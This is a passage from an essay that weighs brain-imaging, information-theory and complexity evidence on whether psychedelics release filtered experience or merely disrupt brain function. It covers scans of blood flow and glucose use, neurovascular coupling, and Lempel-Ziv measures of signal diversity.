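The release and disruption views differ most over information about the world, where a theorem called the data processing inequality limits what any disturbance can achieve. Eyherabide and Samengo (2018), in *Assessing the Relevance of Specific Response Features in the Neural Code*, state it for nerve cells. If a later response depends on a stimulus only through an earlier response, then

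information about the stimulus in the later response ≤ information about the stimulus in the earlier response

Likewise, the best possible guess of the stimulus from the later response alone can't be more accurate than the best possible guess from the earlier one.

Vision involves a chain of this kind, from the retina through the thalamus to the cortex. Zylberberg, Pouget and colleagues (2017), in *Robust information propagation through noisy neural circuits*, point out that the cortex gets only the information that survives the thalamus's own noise and its conversion of the signal into new impulses. The information the brain encodes in turn limits what a person can do. For example, according to *Scaling of sensory information in large neural populations*, the information in the visual cortex about a pattern's direction of drift sets the upper limit on how well one can tell the directions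 apart.

Suppose dots on a screen drift left or right with equal probability, which leaves one bit of uncertainty. An early stage of a volunteer's visual system gets the direction right 90% of the time, which provides 0.53 bits of information. Noise then reverses the signal in 10% of cases before she reports the direction. She is right 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1), and her report carries 0.32 bits. If a drug doubles the noise, so that it reverses the signal in 20% of cases, she is right 74% of the time and her report carries only 0.17 bits. More noise at this step would bring her accuracy closer to 50%, the level of guessing.

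A filter also loses information, but only particular kinds. Suppose the experimenter asks the volunteer only about the colour of the dots, and her brain filters out their direction. If the experimenter then unexpectedly asks which way the dots were moving, she has to guess and is right half the time, even though her early visual system registered the direction correctly 90% of the time. A drug that lifted the filter could raise her score to 82%, or to 90% if it also removed the noise. The inequality allows this because the information had already reached her brain. Adding noise after the filter could not raise her score, because no direction signal would be left at that stage.

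The release view, unlike the impairment view, predicts that volunteers on the drug will do better on tasks where the brain's normal filtering reduces accuracy. The gain should be limited to those tasks. If volunteers improved at everything, they might simply be more alert, and a decline at everything would look like ordinary impairment.

Children provide a model of such a gain. Fu, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Children exhibit superior memory for attended but outdated information compared to adults*, showed people pictures of an animal and three items of clothing for a second and asked where the animal was. After eleven rounds, they unexpectedly asked which animal had just appeared. In their largest experiment, 43 of 50 children aged about five (86%) answered correctly, compared with 23 of 50 adults (46%). The adults had needed to recognise the animal to find it, and 98% answered correctly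 on the next round, when they knew the question might come. They seem to have discarded the animal's identity as soon as they had used it. This selection usually helps. In a version with letters among digits, the adults located the target 99% of the time and the children 94%.

If a psychedelic weakens this kind of selection, adults who take it should do better on the surprise question than adults on placebo. An experimenter would need separate groups, because the question is a surprise only once, and a low dose, because psychedelics also impair working memory. If a clear gain has a probability of 0.5 on the release view and 0.05 on the disruption view, as in the earlier example, finding one would raise belief in release from 50% to 91%, and not finding one would lower it to about 34%.

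Not every release theory makes such a risky prediction. A theory that says only that the brain has a latent capacity for lattices and temples predicts nothing about the animal. Carhart-Harris and Friston think that most of what gets through comes from inside the brain, so a failure would be weaker evidence against their theory. The comparable test of their theory would be whether people on the drug recover lost memories that a record can confirm.

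### When noise helps

Noise can improve detection, an effect called stochastic resonance. Suppose a cell fires only when its input exceeds 10. A faint light gives it an input of 8 and darkness gives it 0, so it never fires, and an observer who relies on it can only guess whether the light is on. Adding random noise between −10 and 10, with every value equally likely, makes the cell fire 40% of the time in the light and still never in the dark. If the light is on half the time, an observer who says "on" whenever the cell fires is right 70% of the time. With noise from −20 to 20, the cell fires 45% of the time in the light but also 25% of the time in the dark, and the observer's accuracy drops to 60%.

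This is consistent with the inequality because the noise enters before the threshold, where the information about the light still exists, and helps some of it get across. *Nonstationary stochastic resonance viewed through the lens of information theory* (2009) notes that the output never contains more information than the original signal did. *What Is Stochastic Resonance?* (McDonnell and Abbott, 2009) adds that noise helps only a nonlinear system that is set up less than ideally. A cell with a threshold of 5, for example, would detect the light every time without any noise.

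The effect occurs in people, though not very reliably. In *Modulation of Visual Contrast Sensitivity with tRNS across the Visual System*, Potok, Post and colleagues (2023) passed a randomly varying current through the scalps of 24 volunteers who were trying to spot faint striped patches. The volunteers could detect fainter patches when the electrodes were over the visual cortex. When the researchers retested each person at their best current strength, the benefit appeared again in the same session but not in a separate one. Stimulating the retina brought no consistent benefit, and *Inconsistent effects of stochastic resonance on human auditory processing* gives reason not to expect much benefit in hearing.

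A psychedelic that only made the visual cortex noisier might therefore help people see very faint things, and the benefit should peak at a middle dose. It should not help them remember an animal that was in plain view for a second, so the surprise question is a better test of release than a faint pattern.

Psychedelics could also improve performance on some tasks without lifting a filter. They widen the pupils, which lets in more light and could change the information the eye takes in. Eyherabide and Samengo show that noise can make a decoder more accurate when it is tuned to the wrong kind of signal, so a later brain area that misreads an earlier one might do better with noisier input. In simulations by Zylberberg and colleagues, two groups of cells that held the same amount of information passed on very different amounts, depending on how their fluctuations were correlated. Psychedelics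 can stop cells from firing in step, so they might increase or decrease how much information gets through. These possibilities are a reason to test several tasks and compare the pattern of gains and losses.

If the drug improved people's answers to the surprise question, a supporter of the disruption view could also say that it had broken the brain's ability to select information. That would be true, but it would concede the point in dispute, because the drug would have let through accurate information that the sober brain had discarded.

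### Expectations on five questions

The views also make predictions about the brain itself, though less sharp ones. The release view predicts more activity, or more varied activity, wherever the new experience arises, but it makes no firm prediction about the total. In Scientific American's *Transcending the Brain*, Kastrup argues that if the brain produces experience, a richer experience must need more metabolism in the activity that underlies it. He thinks a fall in brain activity while experience expands therefore counts against both the release view and the disruption view. This inference is too quick, because the brain could divide the same amount of activity among more patterns, as in the example where entropy more than doubled, and quietening inhibitory cells would save the energy they use.

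Kastrup also expects other kinds of impairment to expand experience. The neuroscientist Sam Harris objected that, if the brain limits the mind, a few hammer blows to the head should produce a spiritual genius. Kastrup answers that most injuries also damage the memory or language a person would need to report an expansion, so it should be seen only in a narrow range of cases. This answer is reasonable, but it weakens the evidence he can draw from those cases, because the release view also predicts an occasional expansion when an injury damages an inhibitor and spares what it was inhibiting.

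The evidence on psychedelics bears on five questions, and the three views lead one to expect different answers.

| Question | Transmission view | Release view | Disruption view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does brain activity fall as experience expands? | Yes, and the further it falls the richer the experience, on Huxley's and Kastrup's versions. James's version implies the reverse. | It falls in whatever does the inhibiting and rises or becomes more varied in what that held back. The total could go either way. | It could rise or fall. Nothing requires a richer experience to go with less activity. |
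| Does the brain enter more states, or only noisier ones? | No firm prediction, since the extra variety need not come from the brain. | More distinct and organised states, which match what people report. | Noisier or unstable activity. Any new order reflects the brain's wiring, like the stripes that produce tunnels. |
| Does more of the world get through? | Yes, possibly including facts that never reached the senses. | Gains where normal selection costs accuracy, with losses on tasks that need selection. Theories about inner material predict this less strongly. | Losses on most tasks, with at most small gains for faint signals. |
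| Does weakening the brain in other ways expand experience? | Yes, across many kinds of impairment, if the person can still remember and report it. | Only if the impairment weakens an inhibitor and spares what it inhibits. | Strange experiences from many causes, without better access to anything real. |
| Can reports of a richer experience be trusted? | Largely, including some reports of contact with a wider reality. | Largely, as to what the experience was like. If there is hidden experience, sober reports leave some of it out. | Only in part. The drug may inflate the sense of richness and insight beyond anything people can demonstrate. |

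## Does brain activity fall as experience expands?

Huxley and Kastrup's version of the transmission view seems easy to test by scanning people on a psychedelic, because they expect experience to widen as brain activity falls. Researchers have done such scans since the 1990s, and whether they saw activity rise or fall has depended largely on what they measured.

### More glucose, less blood

Early scans showed a rise in brain activity. In *Positron emission tomography and fluorodeoxyglucose studies of metabolic hyperfrontality and psychopathology* (1997), Vollenweider, Leenders and colleagues gave ten healthy volunteers 15 or 20 mg of psilocybin and used PET to measure their brains' glucose consumption. Consumption rose across the brain, most in the frontal cortex. In several regions, including the anterior cingulate cortex on the inner surface of the frontal lobes, larger increases correlated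 with stronger psychotic symptoms, especially a disintegrating sense of self.

Other glucose scans gave less clear results. *A pilot study of cerebral metabolism and serotonin 5-HT2A receptor occupancy* cites one in which psilocybin caused smaller changes, with increases in some regions and decreases in others. According to *Knowledge gaps in psychedelic medicalisation*, when researchers adjusted for the overall rise, glucose use was relatively low beneath the cortex and in the occipital lobes, which contain the visual cortex.

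Fifteen years later, a British team got the opposite result. In *Neural correlates of the psychedelic state as determined by fMRI studies*, Carhart-Harris, Erritzoe and colleagues (2012) gave 2 mg of intravenous psilocybin to 30 people who had used hallucinogens before. This is about as strong as 15 mg by mouth, but the effects begin within seconds, so the volunteers went from sober to tripping inside the scanner. The team scanned fifteen of them with arterial spin labelling and the other fifteen with ordinary functional MRI, which measures the blood-oxygen (BOLD) signal.

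In both groups the signal fell in many regions and rose in none. Blood flow fell most in hubs that connect many other regions, such as the thalamus and the anterior and posterior cingulate cortex. In some volunteers, it fell by up to 20% in the posterior cingulate, a core part of the default mode network. People whose flow fell more in the anterior cingulate tended to rate the experience as more intense, with a correlation of −0.55 between change in flow and intensity. Vollenweider's team, by contrast, had found that people with stronger symptoms used more glucose in the same region.

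With only 15 people, the 95% confidence interval for the correlation runs from about −0.83 to −0.05, so the true relation could be strong or almost absent. The team also used a one-tailed test, which is appropriate when researchers predict the direction in advance, but they describe the decreases as a surprise. A two-tailed test would double the p-value to 0.034, still below the usual 0.05 threshold. Another weakness is that everyone in the blood-flow group received placebo before psilocybin, but the BOLD group received them in balanced order and also showed decreases.

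The team wrote that the results fit Huxley's "reducing valve". They proposed that the hubs normally constrain thought and that reducing their activity permits "an unconstrained style of cognition", which is the release view. They were not suggesting that consciousness comes from outside the brain.

They also had to explain the conflict with PET results. The glucose tracer has a half-life of 110 minutes, so a PET image reflects a much longer period than an MRI scan of a few minutes. They suggested that activity might fall at first and rebound later.

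Later research has also found that psilocybin lowers blood flow in the brain. *Acute psilocybin and ketanserin effects on cerebral blood flow* (Larsen, Lindberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that flow in 28 healthy people was about 11.6% lower at the peak of the drug's effect, while ketanserin alone changed it little. Other psychedelics have not shown this fall. Carhart-Harris's team later gave volunteers LSD intravenously and found only modest increases, confined to the visual cortex, according to a Scientific American article he co-wrote, *What Psychedelic Research Can and Cannot Tell Us about Consciousness*. Ayahuasca raised flow in frontal regions. LSD and ayahuasca alter experience at least as strongly as psilocybin, so a trip can't depend on a general fall in blood flow.

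### Weaker rhythms

EEG and MEG do not rely on blood flow to measure brain activity, and they also show a decrease. The review *Psilocybin for Treating Psychiatric Disorders* describes an MEG experiment in which 15 men received psilocybin intravenously. The power, or strength, of their brain rhythms fell between 1 and 50 Hz in the association cortex at the back of the brain and between 8 and 100 Hz at the front. The fast rhythms that appear when someone looks at a pattern or makes a movement did not change.

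LSD has a similar effect. *LSD pushes brain activity toward a more fractal, complex state, study finds* (Dolan, 2026) reports an MEG study in which the drug sped up the alpha rhythm by about 2 Hz and the beta rhythm by about 5 Hz. A rhythm that speeds up can move out of the frequency band being measured and seem weaker than it is, but the researchers concluded that these rhythms had actually weakened.

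However, a rhythm can weaken without cells becoming less active. Suppose a sensor picks up 10,000 cells, each contributing one unit, and 1,000 of them fire in step while the rest fire at random times. The synchronised cells add up to 1,000 units, while the other 9,000 mostly cancel out and add almost nothing. If the drug knocks half of the synchronised cells out of step, every cell stays as active as before, but the signal drops to about 500 units. Its power, which is proportional to the square of the signal, drops to about a quarter of what it was.

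The psilocybin experiment suggests that brain rhythms can weaken without neural activity falling. When the researchers fitted a model of cortical circuits to their recordings, they could explain the weaker rhythms in the posterior cingulate by making the deep cells there more excitable.

### Blood flow without the nerve cells

The weak point of blood-based scans is neurovascular coupling, the link between nerve-cell activity and blood flow, because serotonin receptors occur in blood vessels as well as on nerve cells. As a crude model, suppose that blood flow equals nerve-cell activity multiplied by the blood drawn per unit of activity. If a drug raises activity by 10% and cuts the blood drawn per unit by 20%, flow falls by 12% (1.1 × 0.8 = 0.88). Larsen and colleagues measured a fall of about this size, and a blood-flow scan can't distinguish it from the effect of a 12% drop in activity.

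Carhart-Harris and his colleagues knew of the risk in 2012 and asked the BOLD group to hold their breath. Holding the breath raises carbon dioxide in the blood, which widens the vessels and strengthens the signal regardless of nerve cell activity. The signal responded equally on psilocybin and on placebo, so the team concluded that the drug had not acted directly on the vessels.

*Neurovascular and neuroimaging effects of the hallucinogenic serotonin receptor agonist psilocin* (Spain, Howarth and colleagues, 2015) describes an experiment on rats that shows why that check was not enough. The researchers anaesthetised 12 rats and gave half psilocin and half an inactive solution. They stimulated the rats' whisker pads electrically while an electrode recorded the cortex's electrical response and a laser system imaged blood flow over the same area.

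With two-second bursts of stimulation, psilocin reduced the electrical response at every rate from 1 to 40 pulses a second. The blood-flow response did not shrink at any rate, and it grew at 10 pulses a second. With 16-second bursts, the blood-flow response also grew, while the electrical response did not change significantly. When the rats breathed extra carbon dioxide, their blood flow rose as much on psilocin as without it. The vessels could still widen normally, but their response to nerve-cell activity had changed, which the breath-holding test would not have detected.

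The groups were small, and anaesthesia may affect the results. Spain and colleagues found that psilocin lowered the resting BOLD signal in the part of the cortex that handles touch in anaesthetised rats, whereas *Dose-dependent changes in global brain activity and functional connectivity* reports that psilocybin raised it in awake rats.

In 2025 Jonah Padawer-Curry, Adam Bauer and colleagues tracked nerve-cell activity and the blood signal at the same time across the surface of the mouse cortex. They measured nerve-cell activity by calcium imaging, which detects the calcium that enters cells when they fire. The mice received DOI, a synthetic psychedelic; a drug that blocks the 5-HT2A receptor; both together; saline; or lisuride, which activates the receptor without causing hallucinations (Parimoo 2025, *How Psychedelics Affect Neurovascular Function*). DOI shortened the blood response to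 nerve-cell activity, and adding the blocker prevented this.

The mismatch was clearest in fluctuations that take between 2 and 12 seconds. In this range, DOI reduced nerve-cell activity across much of the cortex but increased it in the frontal and cingulate regions, where the blood signal fell. From the blood signal alone, a researcher would have concluded that activity in these regions had fallen, as Carhart-Harris's team concluded about people in 2012.

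Bauer says in The Transmitter's *Psychedelics muddy fMRI results* (2025) that the coupling between neuronal activity and blood flow changed most in some of the regions that human psychedelic studies most often highlight, including the default mode network and the prefrontal cortex. The team found similar effects in mice given psilocybin and in reanalysed fMRI scans of people on psilocybin, according to WashU's *Psychedelics disrupt normal link between brain's neuronal activity and blood flow*. The human evidence is weaker because those scans contain only the blood signal, so the researchers had to infer the change in coupling from it.

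The direction of the distortion is not settled either. Zirkel, Isaacson and colleagues (2025), in *Psilocybin Prolongs the Neurovascular Coupling Response in Mouse Visual Cortex*, showed moving stripes to awake mice while recording individual nerve cells and the flow in nearby capillaries. Psilocybin left the cells' response to the stripes unchanged, but the extra blood flow lasted longer. The psychedelic DOI shortened it. The team then simulated a brain of 80 regions and changed only the blood response, as psilocybin had changed it in the mice. The regions' BOLD signals rose and fell together more closely, although the activity of the simulated nerve cells was unchanged. Psychedelics can therefore distort measures of functional connectivity as well as activity.

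Psilocybin also seems to act on the large arteries. Larsen and colleagues found that the internal carotids, which supply most of the brain's blood, narrowed by 10.5% in diameter, reducing their cross-sectional area by about 20%. Total flow fell by less than 12%, so unless other arteries made up the difference, blood must have moved faster through the narrowed carotids. We would not expect faster flow if the arteries had narrowed only because the brain needed less blood.

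### What the cells do

Direct recordings from nerve cells don't depend on blood flow, but most come from rodents, and they show no simple rise or fall in activity. PsyPost describes an experiment on slices of mouse prefrontal cortex in which psilocin made about half of the large deep cells fire more and about 30% fire less. In living mice, psilocybin has increased firing in the anterior cingulate cortex. Zirkel and colleagues saw no change in how cells near the surface of the visual cortex responded to the stripes, but they didn't record from the deeper layer, which contains many of the cells with 5-HT2A receptors.

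Rodents also do not reliably show the rise in glucose use that Vollenweider's team saw in people. DMT combined with harmine, which slows its breakdown, produced no significant change in rats, possibly because the dose was too low. Dolan (2026), in *Psilocybin, LSD, and 2C-B leave different fingerprints on the brain*, reports an experiment in which psilocybin, LSD and the synthetic drug 2C-B each changed rats' energy use in a different pattern. *Molecular and Functional Imaging Studies of Psychedelic Drug Action*, a review, concludes that the few PET studies of metabolism and blood flow show higher metabolism despite lower blood flow, which would mean that the drugs alter the relation between the two.

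### The quarrel of 2018

Much of this evidence is newer than the best-known dispute about it. In 2018, Kastrup and Edward Kelly argued in Scientific American (*Misreporting and Confirmation Bias in Psychedelic Research*) that reduced brain activity was the most prominent effect of psychedelics and that neuroscientists were explaining it away. The neuroscientist Anil Seth and five colleagues, including Carhart-Harris, replied in the same magazine. Kastrup answered them on his website in *The fix is worse than the problem*, and Seth responded on his blog, NeuroBanter, in *What psychedelic research can, and cannot, tell us about consciousness* (2018).

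The two sides first disagreed about whether the decreases were real. Seth and his colleagues wrote that the fall in blood flow had "not been well replicated" and cited the LSD study. Larsen and colleagues have since scanned 28 people and found that blood flow does fall under psilocybin, which supports Kastrup and Kelly. Kastrup also objected, fairly, that Seth and his colleagues mentioned the LSD study's small increase in blood flow but left out the widespread fall in MEG power reported in the same paper.

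But Kastrup called MEG power a direct measurement of brain activity, when it mainly measures how many cells fire in step. He also quoted the LSD paper's warning that a drug may act on blood vessels and so make blood flow a poor guide to nerve cell activity. He used the warning to dismiss the increase in the visual cortex, but it applies equally to the decreases reported in 2012. His list of four replications also treats MEG power, blood flow and the BOLD signal as if they were one quantity.

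Kastrup and Kelly's best question was why a vivid trip should come with a decrease in brain activity when scanners detect a clear increase in sleepers who merely dream of clenching a hand. The first reply did not address this, as Kastrup pointed out. Seth later answered that dreams and trips are different and that the overall level of activity is too crude a measure for comparing them.

A better answer is that the dream studies look for activity in a particular region when the dreamer has a particular experience, while most psychedelic scans average over minutes in which the volunteer may have had dozens of experiences. A fair comparison would test whether the brain areas that respond to faces are more active when someone on DMT sees a face than when they don't. If they weren't, Kastrup would have a strong case. The test looks feasible, because in *Human brain effects of DMT assessed via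 EEG-fMRI* volunteers rated the intensity of the experience aloud during the scan and the researchers matched the ratings to changes in the brain.

They also disagreed about whether the size of the brain changes matters. Kastrup and Kelly saw a "formidable chasm" between the enormous change in experience and the small changes in the brain, mainly the rise in signal diversity. Seth and colleagues replied that statistical significance and effect size are what matter. Kastrup was right that significance shows only that an effect is real, not that it is large. But Seth was right that we have no scale for comparing the size of a trip with the size of a change in an MEG recording. A small change in the brain also doesn't show that the brain has little to do with consciousness, since a stroke that destroys a small piece of the brainstem can cause a coma.

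The two sides mostly agreed about the press coverage. Kastrup and Kelly cited a 2014 study that found more *variable* activity in some regions, which journalists and one of its own authors described as more activity. They rightly compared this to confusing acceleration with speed.

Finally, Seth and his colleagues called all such research "entirely irrelevant" to whether the brain produces consciousness. Their claim is close to James's argument that consciousness could depend on the brain without being produced by it, but it is too strong as a general rule. As Kastrup said, a scan result is evidence if one view makes it more likely than another view does. The problem for Kastrup is that a fall in total activity is not more likely on one view than on the other.

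### Why a lower total would not favour the valve

Even if better scans confirm that total brain activity falls on psychedelics, the regions producing the new experience could still become more active. About a fifth of the nerve cells in the cortex are inhibitory, and whole networks can hold others back, so much of the brain's activity suppresses other activity. For example, if hubs account for 30 units of activity and the regions they restrain for 70, a drug that cuts the hubs to 15 and lets the other regions rise to 75 would lower the total from 100 to 90. The release view can therefore predict the same fall as Huxley's valve, without assuming that any consciousness comes from outside the brain.

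The 2012 team explained their own results similarly. They proposed that psilocybin excites inhibitory cells, either directly or by exciting large cells that drive them, and that the inhibitory cells then quieten the large cells in the hubs. The direct route has less support. *Psilocybin as Transformative Fast‐Acting Antidepressant* (Adebo, Bonnet and colleagues, 2025) notes that in the rat cortex the 5-HT2A receptor is sparse on one major class of inhibitory cells and occurs mainly on the large excitatory cells. The indirect route remains possible. Either way, some cells would work harder to silence others, so a hub could use more glucose while sending out fewer signals.

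A fall in brain activity also does little to support the transmission view, because its defenders disagree about what to expect. Suppose a fall has a probability of 0.9 on Huxley's version and 0.1 on James's, in which a busier brain lets more through. Someone who finds the two versions equally plausible should then give a fall a probability of 0.5 on the transmission view. If its probability on the release view is also 0.5, finding a fall favours neither view. It would support the transmission view only for someone already committed to Huxley's version, and would multiply the odds of that version against the release view by only 1.8 (0.9 ÷ 0.5).

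A fall in activity would be more telling if it occurred in every area that could produce visions while a person was having them, because that would be a problem for both the release and disruption views. The evidence on this is mixed. In the 2012 study, psilocybin lowered the BOLD signal in some higher visual areas, but the blood-flow scans did not show the same fall. LSD raised blood flow in the visual cortex. The BOLD signal and blood-flow scans both depend on blood, so neither shows what the visual cells were doing.

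### Settling the sign

*Knowledge gaps in psychedelic medicalisation* calls for new glucose PET studies that use modern methods and combine them with fMRI. A combined PET-MRI scanner could settle whether brain activity rises or falls in people. Each volunteer would receive psilocybin and placebo on separate visits, in random order. A slow infusion would hold the drug's effect steady for an hour, and a continuous supply of tracer would let the researchers follow glucose use minute by minute. Arterial spin labelling would measure blood flow at the same time. The researchers would have to measure glucose use in absolute amounts, because figures relative to the brain's average can't show whether that average has changed.

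If glucose use rose while blood flow fell, the decreases measured in 2012 would mostly reflect blood vessels and altered coupling between neural activity and blood flow. If both fell, the brain as a whole really would be using less energy. If glucose use fell for the first ten minutes and then rose, the 2012 team's suggested rebound would explain the conflict with the early PET scans.

Measurements of glucose use still can't show whether the energy goes to cells that excite other cells or cells that inhibit them. Some people with epilepsy have electrodes in their brains so that surgeons can locate the source of their seizures. If these patients could safely take a psychedelic, researchers could record single cells in the hubs and the visual cortex and often tell the two kinds apart by the shape of their electrical impulses. The release view predicts that the restraining cells would become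 less active and the cells they restrain would become more active while the patient reports visions.

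## Does the brain enter more states, or only noisier ones?

The variety of brain activity might distinguish between the release and disruption views better than its total amount does. Brain recordings become more varied on psychedelics, but the most popular measure of variety is highest for pure noise.

### Cutting a signal into pieces

Lempel-Ziv complexity measures how hard a string of symbols is to compress. The method behind it led to the "zip" format for computer files. In the original 1976 version, you read a string of 0s and 1s from left to right and split it into pieces. Each piece is the longest run of digits you can copy from earlier in the string, plus the next digit. The complexity is the number of pieces.

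Here is a regular string of 16 digits, cut up in this way:

0 | 1 | 01010101010101

The first 0 and the first 1 are new. After that you can copy from two places back all the way to the end, so the string has only 3 pieces. An irregular string of the same length has 7:

0 | 1 | 00 | 11 | 101 | 000 | 0101

The number of pieces depends on the order of the digits. If you sorted the irregular string so that all its 0s came first, it would have only 3 pieces, although the proportion of 0s and 1s would be the same. By contrast, the entropy in the earlier example of four brain patterns depends only on how often each pattern occurs.

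To apply the measure to the brain, researchers first have to turn a recording into digits. Schartner, Carhart-Harris and colleagues (2017), in *Increased spontaneous MEG signal diversity*, did this by writing a 1 whenever the strength of an MEG signal was above its average for a two-second stretch and a 0 whenever it was below. Each stretch gave 1,200 digits. (They used a later version of the algorithm, but the principle is the same.)

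A long run of coin tosses contains little that you can copy, so it scores about as high as a string can. Schartner and colleagues divided each score by the score of the same digits in random order, so 1 on their scale means complete randomness. Shuffling the letters of a novel would raise its score, yet Carhart-Harris (2026), in *The entropic brain today*, compares a high-scoring signal to classical literature and a low-scoring one to a language learner repeating the same few words.

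### A rise on three drugs

Schartner and colleagues compared recordings of 15 people on LSD, 14 on psilocybin and 19 on ketamine, all resting with their eyes open, with recordings of the same people on placebo. The scores rose on all three drugs, but part of the rise came from a weaker alpha rhythm. A strong rhythm repeats itself, which makes the recording easier to compress and lowers its score, so any drug that weakens the rhythm will tend to raise the score. To correct for this, they scrambled the timing of the waves in each recording while keeping the strength of every frequency, then divided the original recording's score by the scrambled version's.

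After the correction, scores at single points in the brain were still higher in 14 of the 15 people on LSD, all 19 on ketamine and 12 of the 14 on psilocybin. The average rise was statistically significant for LSD and ketamine but not for psilocybin (p = 0.17).

The correction also shrank the effect. Before it, 14 of the 15 people on LSD showed a large rise, which the team defined as a gap of more than 0.7 standard deviations between stretches on the drug and stretches on placebo. After it, nobody on any of the drugs did. If the corrected scores follow a bell curve, then for every volunteer, a random two-second stretch on the drug had at most about a 69% chance of scoring higher than a random stretch on placebo.

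Schartner and colleagues had earlier found that the same measures fall in propofol anaesthesia and in deep sleep, which is the basis of their single scale of conscious level. But these data can't show how large the rise under LSD is relative to those falls, because they give no figures for comparing the sizes and the recordings were of different kinds. The anaesthesia study used scalp EEG, and the sleep study used electrodes inside the skull. The best evidence for a single scale comes from experiments on rats and cats, cited by Carhart-Harris, in which ketamine raised complexity at low doses and lowered it at anaesthetic doses.

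Even so, a measure that works at the low end of a scale may not work at the high end. People faint when their blood pressure drops too far, but high blood pressure does not make them more awake than usual.

### New patterns of connection

Researchers can also define a set of brain states in advance and count how many occur. Tagliazucchi, Carhart-Harris and colleagues did this in *Enhanced repertoire of brain dynamical states during the psychedelic experience* (2014), using scans of the 15 people in the blood-oxygen group of the 2012 psilocybin study. They picked four places, two in the hippocampus (a structure important for memory) and two in the anterior cingulate cortex. In any stretch of time, the signals of each of the six pairs either rise and fall together or do not, which gives 2⁶ = 64 possible patterns of connection.

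The entropy of these patterns increased after psilocybin. Some of the patterns seen after psilocybin had not occurred before the infusion or on placebo, and these were among the most densely connected. This is the most direct support for the idea that the drugs allow the brain to enter more states.

This is thin support, however. The effect appeared only when the team used stretches of about a minute or more, and each scan had six minutes after the infusion. With one-minute stretches, 15 people give 90 stretches for 64 patterns, so a pattern that appears only on psilocybin may just be rare. Tagliazucchi and colleagues admit that ordinary statistics can't easily test such cases. They also chose the four places because activity there had become more variable on psilocybin. In the same scans, signals in the higher regions of the cortex moved closer to uncorrelated noise.

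A bigger repertoire does not require organisation either. If each of the six links is present 10% of the time, independently of the others, the entropy of the patterns is 2.8 bits. If each is present 20% of the time, still independently, the entropy is 4.3 bits.

### Brains out of step

In *Psilocybin desynchronizes the human brain*, Siegel, Subramanian and colleagues (2024) studied fewer people in much more depth. They enrolled seven volunteers, analysed six, and scanned each about 18 times, including after 25 mg of psilocybin and after 40 mg of methylphenidate (Ritalin), a stimulant that raised the heart rate by a similar amount. Functional connectivity changed 3.5 times as much on psilocybin as it ordinarily does from one day to the next, but only 1.1 times as much on methylphenidate. The change on psilocybin was about as large as the difference between two people's brains. One volunteer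 vomited half an hour after a dose, and the scans from that session looked like scans taken without a drug.

Psilocybin mainly reduced synchrony between regions that normally work in step. Siegel and colleagues measured this by how many separate patterns are needed to account for a whole scan. The score is 0 if activity at every point in the brain follows the same course over time and 1 if every point varies independently, so noise gets the top score on this measure too. The score rose by about 0.05 on psilocybin, with the largest increase in the association cortex, and it also rose in an older set of LSD scans.

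These are blood-oxygen signals, which psychedelics can distort without any change in neural activity, but the pattern agrees with the weaker rhythms in MEG. We can't tell from it whether the regions that became less synchronized were doing something new or performing their usual functions less reliably.

Scans of ayahuasca drinkers hint that the brain changes in a structured way. Viol, Palhano-Fontes and colleagues (2016), in *Shannon entropy of brain functional complex networks*, mapped which brain regions were linked in nine people before and after they drank it. Afterwards, some regions had many more links than others, which raised the entropy of the network in every person. In standard network models, random rewiring reduces the number of tight local clusters and shortens the routes between distant regions. In the ayahuasca scans, the clusters became tighter and the routes longer, so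 Viol and colleagues conclude that the change was not simply more randomness. In a later analysis of seven of these people, Viol, Viswanathan and colleagues (2022), in *Information parity on cortical functional brain networks increases under psychedelic influences*, found that pairs of regions also had more similar positions in the network. They read this as reorganisation, since disorder should not make regions more alike. But nobody received a placebo, and all the volunteers were regular drinkers from a church that uses ayahuasca. Siegel and colleagues also summarise earlier scans of psychedelics as showing more integration across the whole brain, whereas longer routes suggest less.

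### Something to look at

If signal diversity tracks how much a person is experiencing, it should rise when a sober person has more to experience. *Effects of External Stimulation on Psychedelic State Neurodynamics* (Mediano, Rosas and colleagues, 2024) used MEG recordings of 17 people on 75 micrograms of LSD and on placebo. The volunteers rested with their eyes closed, listened to ambient music with their eyes closed, looked at a dot, and watched a silent nature documentary. On placebo, opening the eyes raised Lempel-Ziv complexity, and so did adding music or film. *Increased Entropic Brain Dynamics during DeepDream-Induced Altered Perceptual Phenomenology* reports that it can also rise without a drug when people watch a hallucination-like video made by an image-recognition program.

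This is the best reason to think the measure is related to richness, but opening the eyes also weakens the alpha rhythm, which would raise the score by itself.

LSD raised diversity in all four conditions, but less when the volunteers had their eyes open. In the team's statistical model, the drug added 0.047 to the score with eyes closed and 0.031 with eyes open. Mediano and colleagues suggest that outside stimuli compete with the internal imagery LSD produces. Siegel and colleagues similarly found that matching pictures to spoken phrases reduced the desynchronisation in their volunteers.

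Competition is one explanation, but added noise could have the same result. Random errors change a repetitive string much more than a varied one, because the varied string is already closer to random.

### Sending in a pulse

To get past this problem, researchers can stimulate the brain and measure the response. A coil held against the head sends a brief magnetic pulse into a patch of cortex, and EEG records the activity that spreads from it. The researchers repeat the pulse, usually a few hundred times, and keep only the activity that reliably follows it. They then apply Lempel-Ziv compression to that activity to calculate the perturbational complexity index.

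Averaging the recordings from many pulses reduces the noise. Suppose the background activity at one electrode varies randomly by about 10 units and the pulse adds 2 units at a particular moment. The response is invisible in a single recording, but averaging over 200 pulses shrinks the random part to about 10 ÷ √200 = 0.7 units, so the 2-unit response stands out.

A response scores low if it dies out near the coil, because there is little of it, or if it is the same everywhere, because it compresses easily. A pulse scores high only if it affects many regions, each differently, and does so every time. The index is high in wakefulness and dreams, and low in dreamless sleep and under most anaesthetics.

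Ort, Smallridge and colleagues (2023), in *TMS-EEG and resting-state EEG applied to altered states of consciousness*, gave 22 healthy people psilocybin on one day and placebo on another, in random order and without telling them which. Most doses were 15 or 20 mg. The team delivered 200 pulses to each of three places along the top of the brain. Volunteers reported strong effects, with higher ratings on ten of eleven scales of altered consciousness, but the index did not change significantly at any of the three places. Their resting EEG did become more diverse when their eyes were closed. Farnes, Juel and colleagues (2020), in *Increased signal diversity/complexity of spontaneous EEG, but not evoked EEG responses*, found the same pattern with ketamine. Ten people on low doses had more diverse resting activity, but their responses to the pulse were no more complex.

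Ort and colleagues conclude that psilocybin makes ongoing brain activity more chaotic but doesn't change the brain's ability to sustain complex interactions. This counts against the simplest version of each view. We would expect the brain's responses to become more complex if the drug let it enter many new, organised states, and less complex if the drug disordered the cortex.

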